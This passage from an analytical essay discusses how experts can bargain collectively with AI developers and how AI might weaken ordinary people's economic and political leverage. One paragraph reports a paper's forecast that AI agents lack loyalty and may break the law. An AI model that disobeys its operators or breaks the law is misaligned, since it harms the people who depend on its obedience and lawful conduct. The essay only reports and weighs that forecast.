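The first three steps are largely sound. Printing and broadcasting also made copying cheaper, and governments responded by strengthening copyright and patents. The United States also funded basic research directly during the Cold War. AI goes further than a printing press because it can turn a collection of works into an ability that competes with the people who made those works. The first step needs a qualification, because a producer with a steady supply of new information can still charge for it, as publishers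 do for their news feeds.

The fourth step is more speculative, and Vincent and colleagues describe some of its consequences that way. They fear that people who now contribute to free software or open science will stop if they come to believe their work mainly enriches large companies. The questions from Common Voice's contributors fit this prediction. But people also share knowledge for reputation, enjoyment or principle, and some of the communities Mozilla worked with still preferred fully open licences.

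On regulation, Vincent and colleagues argue that AI companies have too much political influence and that governments would struggle to coordinate across borders. They also argue that open models don't help enough if the best models stay closed or if only rich companies can profit from the open ones. Yet the collective bargaining they propose would itself need regulators to make clear that information producers may bargain together, so it would depend on regulation rather than replace it.

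The sixth step has a drawback: withholding information denies it to people who could have used it without leaving less for anyone else. If a cooperative's medical notes would help 50 developers but its price is too high for 30 of them, patients lose whatever those 30 would have built. Public funding avoids this by paying for information and releasing it to everybody. Vincent and colleagues worry that producers would then depend on patrons whose support might not last. They also expect bargaining to improve AI, because people give better information to a project in which they have a stake. This is plausible, but it needs a test that compares contributors who have a real share in the results with contributors who don't.

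### Free riders and cheap outsiders

A member of a group that refuses to sell can gain by selling secretly. The ten specialists' records together raise a model's worth from 40 to 100. If the specialists bargain as one and receive half the value they add, they get 30, or 3 each. But if a single set of records is enough to raise the model's worth to 80, one specialist who breaks away and sells first can get half of that increase, or 20. The other nine then have only half of the remaining increase, or 10, to share. Since everyone would like to be first, the developer can also make them compete and pay the winner much less than 20.

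An outsider can do the same harm. If an eleventh specialist in another country sells similar records for almost nothing, the developer's fallback rises from 40 to 80, and the group's price falls from 30 to 10 even if all ten members remain loyal.

Contracts can stop members from leaving during a negotiation. A group can also collect conditional pledges, which bind nobody until, say, nine-tenths of the profession has signed. Members then needn't fear being the only one to refuse, though they may still be tempted to sell once everyone has joined. The law can also cover people outside the group. Nordic countries, for example, have long allowed some collective licences to include copyright owners who never joined the licensing society, unless they opt out. Such laws can't bind experts abroad or remove public textbooks.

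### Whether the law allows a group to set a price

Competition law generally forbids independent sellers from agreeing on prices. US law exempts employees' unions from much of this restriction, but freelancers and businesses usually don't have this exemption. A hospital's nurses can bargain together over pay, but self-employed translators who set a common price for their archives might be breaking the law. The lawsuits over whether Mercor's contractors are really employees could affect whether those contractors can legally bargain together, as well as whether they are owed overtime pay.

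Vincent and colleagues regard competition law as perhaps the most fundamental obstacle, because fear of prosecution can stop people organising even where a court would have allowed it. They ask competition authorities to issue guidance or create a safe harbour, a rule that protects arrangements meeting stated conditions. US states might also be able to authorise some bargaining under a doctrine that shields certain state policies from federal competition law.

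The authorities would have good reason to attach conditions to a safe harbour. Vincent and colleagues concede that collective action could create a harmful labour cartel. If every radiologist joined one organisation, it could keep prices high for hospitals and patients for years. These conditions could limit a group's size, require it to admit any qualified person, or forbid it to stop members from practising their profession.

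### Data that developers already have

Organising late earns the specialists very little, even if all ten act together, because the model has already learned most of what they know. They are in the same position as the pathologist who asked for a second fee.

The group would need something else to bargain with. It could offer new cases, refuse to test the next model, or enforce any legal right it has over the old records. A data strike is therefore most useful in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as tax law, and might take a very long time to work in a field like Latin grammar. Workers can also do what the actors did and bargain over where their employer may use the model.

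### Dividing the money

Cullen and colleagues found that collective ownership can raise members' total pay, but the members still have to agree on how to divide it. Suppose a cooperative has 100 members and ten of them supply nine-tenths of the value. If it divides income equally, those ten receive a tenth of the money and would probably do better by leaving. If it pays by contribution, for instance using Shapley values, the other 90 share the remaining tenth and, with one vote each, can reject that rule.

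A mixed rule may hold the group together. For example, the cooperative could divide half of the income equally and half by contribution. The ten most valuable members would then receive half of the total between them, compared with a tenth under an equal split. The other members would share the remaining half, compared with a tenth if payment depended on contribution alone. The cooperative would be wise to choose a rule before there is any money to divide, when members are less sure which rule would favour them.

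### Smaller developers

A licence fee can do more harm to a start-up than to the large company that contributors want to restrain. A developer with billions in revenue can easily pay $5 million, but a start-up with $2 million in the bank cannot. If only the largest companies can afford licensed data, they face fewer competitors, and contributors have fewer potential buyers when the licence comes up for renewal.

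Vincent and colleagues suggest that a shared data collection could be free for everyone except market leaders. Groups could also charge a percentage of revenue. At 2 percent, a start-up earning $200,000 would pay $4,000, while a company earning $1 billion from the same data would pay $20 million. The contract would have to cover cases where a large company buys the start-up or trains on its model's answers, because the large company could otherwise use the start-up's discount to avoid the full fee.

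### What a group needs before it refuses

The number of people who must join a data strike depends on what they withhold. A walkout by half of a film's actors stops shooting, but if half of the ten specialists withhold their records, the developer still has five sets, and one would provide most of what it needs. A strike over interchangeable records therefore needs almost everyone who has them. Its organisers should identify the other sources, including public text and existing models, before counting supporters.

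Members must also control what they promise to withhold. A group of hospital doctors may include every expert in a disease and still have no leverage if their employers own the case notes and are willing to sell them. The doctors would then do better to bargain with the hospitals. They could ask for a share of any licence fee, or for the right to approve the licence, and support the demand by refusing work that the hospitals need every day.

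A group can refuse only for as long as its members can afford to. Suppose 200 specialists each give up $500 a month in paid testing while they hold out for a better contract. A six-month refusal costs them $600,000. If the developer expects to earn an extra $1 million a month with their approval, it loses $6 million, but it may still be able to hold out for longer. A fund that replaced half of the specialists' lost income would need $300,000. Without one, the developer could reasonably expect the poorest members to give in first.

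Someone must also have authority to accept an offer. QuitGPT attracted far more people than work in most professions, but it could not promise that they would return if OpenAI changed its policy. A cooperative or union can promise its members' data or labour in return for concessions, which gives the developer a reason to make them. It can also monitor whether the developer keeps its side of the agreement.

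## What lost or lasting leverage means for the balance of power

Unions can use their leverage to win members more pay or a say in how an employer uses AI. Some writers think far more depends on whether people keep such leverage. They argue that governments and companies treat ordinary people fairly well partly because they need their work and knowledge, and that if that need disappeared, people would lose political influence as well as income.

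### From economic need to political influence

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago compares advanced AI to oil. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to build schools, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. In what political scientists call a rentier state, the government gets its money from a resource such as oil and has much less reason to invest in schools. Drago expects that if AI can replace most workers, governments and companies will similarly get their money from AI and lose their incentive to invest in people.

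People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that institutions' need for human work may protect people more than these choices do. A state needs its citizens' taxes. It also needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and officials and judges, who use discretion when they apply the law. AI could take over part of each role.

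Drago mainly worries about powerful people who no longer need anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think even the powerful could lose control, without any AI system plotting against them. A company that insisted on human review of every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that did the same might fall behind its enemies. Each would therefore hand over more decisions to AI than its leaders would like.

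Both arguments are about all the work people do, of which selling knowledge to AI developers is only a small part. A nurse who can't get a fee for training data still treats patients, pays tax and can go on strike. The nurse loses that leverage only if the hospital can manage without nurses. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of the US economy has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. AI's effects on wages in the most exposed occupations have also been modest so far. However, Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion is a forecast about much more capable AI, and it remains untested.

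### What oil states suggest

The closest evidence comes from countries that depend on income from natural resources. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in countries like Oman built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt.

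Norway did better still. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Research by Masi and Ricciuti suggests that this order matters, since most states became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A government has less reason to serve its citizens when its money doesn't come from them, but it may still do so.

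AI could still be worse than oil for citizens' bargaining power. Oman's ruler needed soldiers to put down a revolt, and soldiers have families. Dictators have always needed a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that obedient AI could remove this need. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, arguing that AI agents lack loyalty and may break the law, while automation leaves an authoritarian state with more redundant and angry citizens. The two papers disagree largely about how reliably AI will obey whoever runs it, which we can't learn from the history of oil states.

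### Influence that doesn't depend on a sale

People can vote, sue and own shares whether or not anyone wants their data. Most pensioners, for example, do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies compete for their votes and protect their pensions. But working people pay for those pensions, and support them partly because they expect to retire themselves. If most people lived on payments funded by AI, the owners of the AI would not expect to depend on those payments one day.

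Governments could tax AI and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would move the problem instead of solving it, because the government would depend less on its citizens for taxes while they came to depend on it for income. *Position* (2026) therefore proposes passing a token tax, a tax on AI use, before governments lose their incentive to look after people. The paper overstates its case when it lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. But its point about timing is sound, because voters can more easily insist on a new tax while they still pay most of the existing ones.

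Such a tax would also have an economic cost. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that developers supply less AI when a government taxes their excess profits, but its model can't be used to calculate the exact size of that cost.

Shares provide an income without a job or a government payment, but they give small shareholders little control. Someone with $5,000 in a company worth $1 trillion has one vote in 200 million, if every share carries a vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that if labour's share of income shrank a great deal, most income would go to owners of capital and land unless governments redistributed it, and others would find it increasingly hard to catch up through work. Because people tend to buy shares out of their wages, wide share ownership would protect them best if it came before wages fell.

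Consumer choice has the same weakness. Household spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, so companies have good reason to please customers. But most customers have money because they work, and a boycott by people with nothing to spend would put no pressure on companies.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that forecasts like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict and include only feedback that makes the problem worse. Jedlička compares people's reaction to AI to a bank run, in which a rumour can ruin a sound bank because customers act on it. People who expect AI to make them powerless might likewise strike, organise or change the law long before it does. Meta's employees organised against keystroke tracking while the company still needed them, which fits this account.

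Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies profiting from AI would spend some of the profit on influencing politics and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but upheaval could leave them with fewer protections as easily as with more.

Cheap expertise may also give some people power they never had. Suppose a landlord pays a lawyer $1,000 to handle an eviction and the tenant can't afford one. If both can get good advice from an AI model for $2, the landlord saves $998, but the tenant gains advice they couldn't get before. The tenant's chances improve even though neither the tenant nor the lawyer has any leverage over the model's developer. The benefit shrinks if the landlord can pay for a much better model, so it depends on good models staying cheap.

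### A model of one's own

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, propose that people stay economically important by keeping control of what they know. They build on a 1945 essay in which the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because useful knowledge, such as what a café's neighbours keep asking for, is scattered among millions of people. Drago and Laine call tacit knowledge "the bedrock for maintaining human relevance". They want each person to have AI that is trained on that person's knowledge and acts for them, and to keep the money it earns. They founded a company, Workshop Labs, to build such models.

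Gwern's *Guardian Angels* similarly suggests models that imitate their user's values and preferences to amplify the user's work without replacing them. Brookings' *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC* also describes a likely division of labour in which developers train the core abilities centrally and the personal part stays on the user's device.

That division limits what the personal part can earn. Suppose a garden designer's own model gives advice worth $100 to a customer, and a free general model gives advice worth $60. The designer can charge at most $40. If the next general model gives advice worth $90, the limit falls to $10, although nobody has taken anything from the designer. Selling the model's answers would also let a rival train on them. In *Small personalized language models*, Raffel favours personal models but warns that their owners would need ways to prevent theft.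 A stolen model would give the thief a working imitation of the designer's judgement, which is more useful than a folder of old plans.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) starts from the same essay by Hayek and reaches a much less hopeful conclusion. In its theory, a café chain decides whether the head office or the local managers should own the cafés. If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, it is more efficient for the manager to own the café. The manager could then profit from that knowledge even without the chain, which gives the manager a stronger reason to keep learning.

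Once AI can record the knowledge and transfer it, head office can own that too. Central ownership is then certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when head office directs the cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value the manager could produce without head office. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever coordination makes the effort more than 1.6 times as productive. If α is zero, any gain from coordination is enough.

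Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They also warn that concentrated economic power can become concentrated political power. They find early evidence largely consistent with the predicted pattern, but the studies they cite on industry concentration concern older information technology. Their condition is about total output, so the chain could produce more while the manager earned less.

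Their theory gives some support to Drago and Laine's plan, because a manager whose knowledge is never recorded still has a strong claim to run the café. In practice, though, the chain owns the tills and the sales data, and it may learn enough about the neighbourhood from those.

Workshop Labs has since joined Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, which runs Tinker, a service that lets customers train open-weight models on their own data. In *One Year of Tinker* (2026), Thinking Machines promises that customers own all their content and that the company never trains on it. It also reports that business customers have trained models that beat the leading general models on the customers' own tasks. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is betting that businesses want AI they can customise, rather than simply rent from a few labs.

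This keeps one part of the original idea, since it spreads control beyond the largest developers. But the customer is often a company. If an insurer trains a model on its underwriters' decisions, the promise protects the insurer from Thinking Machines but gives the underwriters no protection from their employer.

### Three markets for the same skill

When an expert loses leverage, the money goes to someone else, and competition largely determines who. Suppose architects pay a planning specialist $500 to prepare each application. If a model learns to prepare them equally well at a running cost of $5, that leaves a gain of $495 per application to divide.

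| Market | Price of the AI's work | Most the specialist can now charge | Architect saves | AI developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant developer | $450 | $450 | $50 | $445 |
| Several close rivals | $40 | $40 | $460 | $35 |
| Free open-weight model | $6 | $6 | $494 | Nothing (the company that runs it keeps $1) |

A dominant developer only has to charge a little less than the specialist, so the architect saves a little and the homeowner who commissioned the plans may see no difference. The specialist could stay in business at $450 for a while. But if specialists gave up and nobody trained new ones, the developer could raise its price above $500 because architects would have no alternative.

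With several close rivals, most of the gain goes to the architects. If architects also compete with each other, they have to pass it on to homeowners through cheaper plans. An architect with no local competitors can keep the saving by charging the old price. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, makes the general point that higher productivity can lead to higher wages, lower prices, shorter hours, bigger profits or fewer jobs, depending on competition, ownership and workers' bargaining power.

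An open-weight model brings the price down to roughly the cost of the computing. Every architect can run the model as easily as the specialist can, so the specialist needs something to add, such as a good relationship with the planning office.

The specialist's old trade suffers in all three markets, but the developer's position varies widely, and so does what the specialist could have charged for teaching the model. Suppose there are 10,000 applications a year, and the specialist is the only possible teacher and receives half of what the skill earns the developer. A dominant developer would earn $4.45 million a year from the skill, so the specialist would receive about $2.2 million. A developer with several close rivals would earn $35 an application, so even if it handled all 10,000, it would earn only $350,000 and the specialist would receive $175,000. With a free model, the developer would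 earn nothing from the skill, so there would be nothing to share. Commoditization weakens both experts and developers because both are trying to charge for the same skill.

An expert might therefore do better selling to a monopolist, but only if no one else could teach the skill. If a hundred interchangeable specialists faced one buyer, they would get almost nothing and customers would still pay nearly the old price, which is the worst of these outcomes for everyone except the developer.

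The market at the end of 2026 is somewhere between the last two rows of the table, with several close rivals at the top and open-weight models some months behind. How long this will last is uncertain, and the rising cost of computing could push the market towards a single winner.

### Who collects when the skill is free

Even when expertise becomes cheap, users may not keep the saving. Suppose every architect uses the same drawing software. The software's owner adds the free model and raises its fee by $300 per application. Architects still save $194, so they pay. The software company supplied neither the specialist's knowledge nor the model, but it takes most of the gain because it controls the software they all use. The owner of scarce computing power could do much the same by raising the price of running the model.

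Part of Thinking Machines' business is giving away the parameters of its own model, Inkling, and charging for training on its computers through a service called Tinker. *Inkling* (2026) describes the release as meant to let people make the model their own. The model has 975 billion parameters, so most people who may download it have no machine that could run it. Tinker customers can switch from one company's open-weight model to another's and still rent the computing from Thinking Machines.

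Marciniak warns that a choice of models can hide this kind of dependence. Models that seem to compete may run in the same company's data centres, use the same supplier's chips or reach people through the same platform. A business that has adapted its files, security and staff training to one provider will also find it expensive to leave. Alongside ordinary competition law, Marciniak recommends rules that make different systems work together, publicly funded research capacity and a say for workers, none of which requires people to have data that a developer wants.

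A specialist who alone knew how the planning office applied its latest rules could still collect much of the gain that would otherwise go to the software company.

### Limits on use instead of money

People with some leverage can ask a developer for a payment or for limits on what it does. Suppose the physiotherapists' cooperative has notes worth $100,000 to a developer, and an equal split would give the cooperative $50,000. Its members worry that insurers will use the model to refuse treatment. Forbidding that use would cost the developer $40,000 in lost sales. The developer could accept the ban, pay the cooperative $10,000, and still keep $50,000. Members who care a lot about their patients may well prefer that deal.

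The ban would also protect patients who never joined the cooperative, whereas a payment goes only to members. The ban would last as long as the contract, even after the model had learned everything in the notes.

Spirit's flight attendants, Hollywood's actors and Meta's staff all got companies to change their conduct, but none of them won payment for their data. These are only three cases, and the pressure came more from jobs, publicity and politicians than from the value of their data. Still, they suggest that companies will sometimes agree to limits that cost them little when they would refuse to pay for data.

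Limits are harder to check than payments. A cooperative can see whether $10,000 has arrived, but it can't see which customers use a model or whether a successor model retains what the first one learned from the notes. The cooperative may also have mixed motives, because if it earned 2 percent of the developer's revenue, every use it ruled out would reduce its own income.

Competition makes limits on how models are used harder to maintain. If one developer refuses a use, a rival may step in, as OpenAI did when Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract. An open-weight model's licence can forbid a use, but the developer can't watch what people do on their own computers. Contributors therefore have the least control over how others use their knowledge in the market where users pay the lowest prices.

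A dominant developer could enforce limits on nearly everyone, but it would also choose those limits. Marciniak calls this private governance. A company's terms of service can determine what research people may do with a model, what they may write and who loses access. Marciniak considers the danger greatest when people need the service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal.

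Legislation can avoid part of this trade-off, because a law against using AI to refuse treatment would apply to every insurer, regardless of which model it used or who had taught that model. Passing such a law takes votes, and the physiotherapists and their patients can still vote even if no developer needs their notes.
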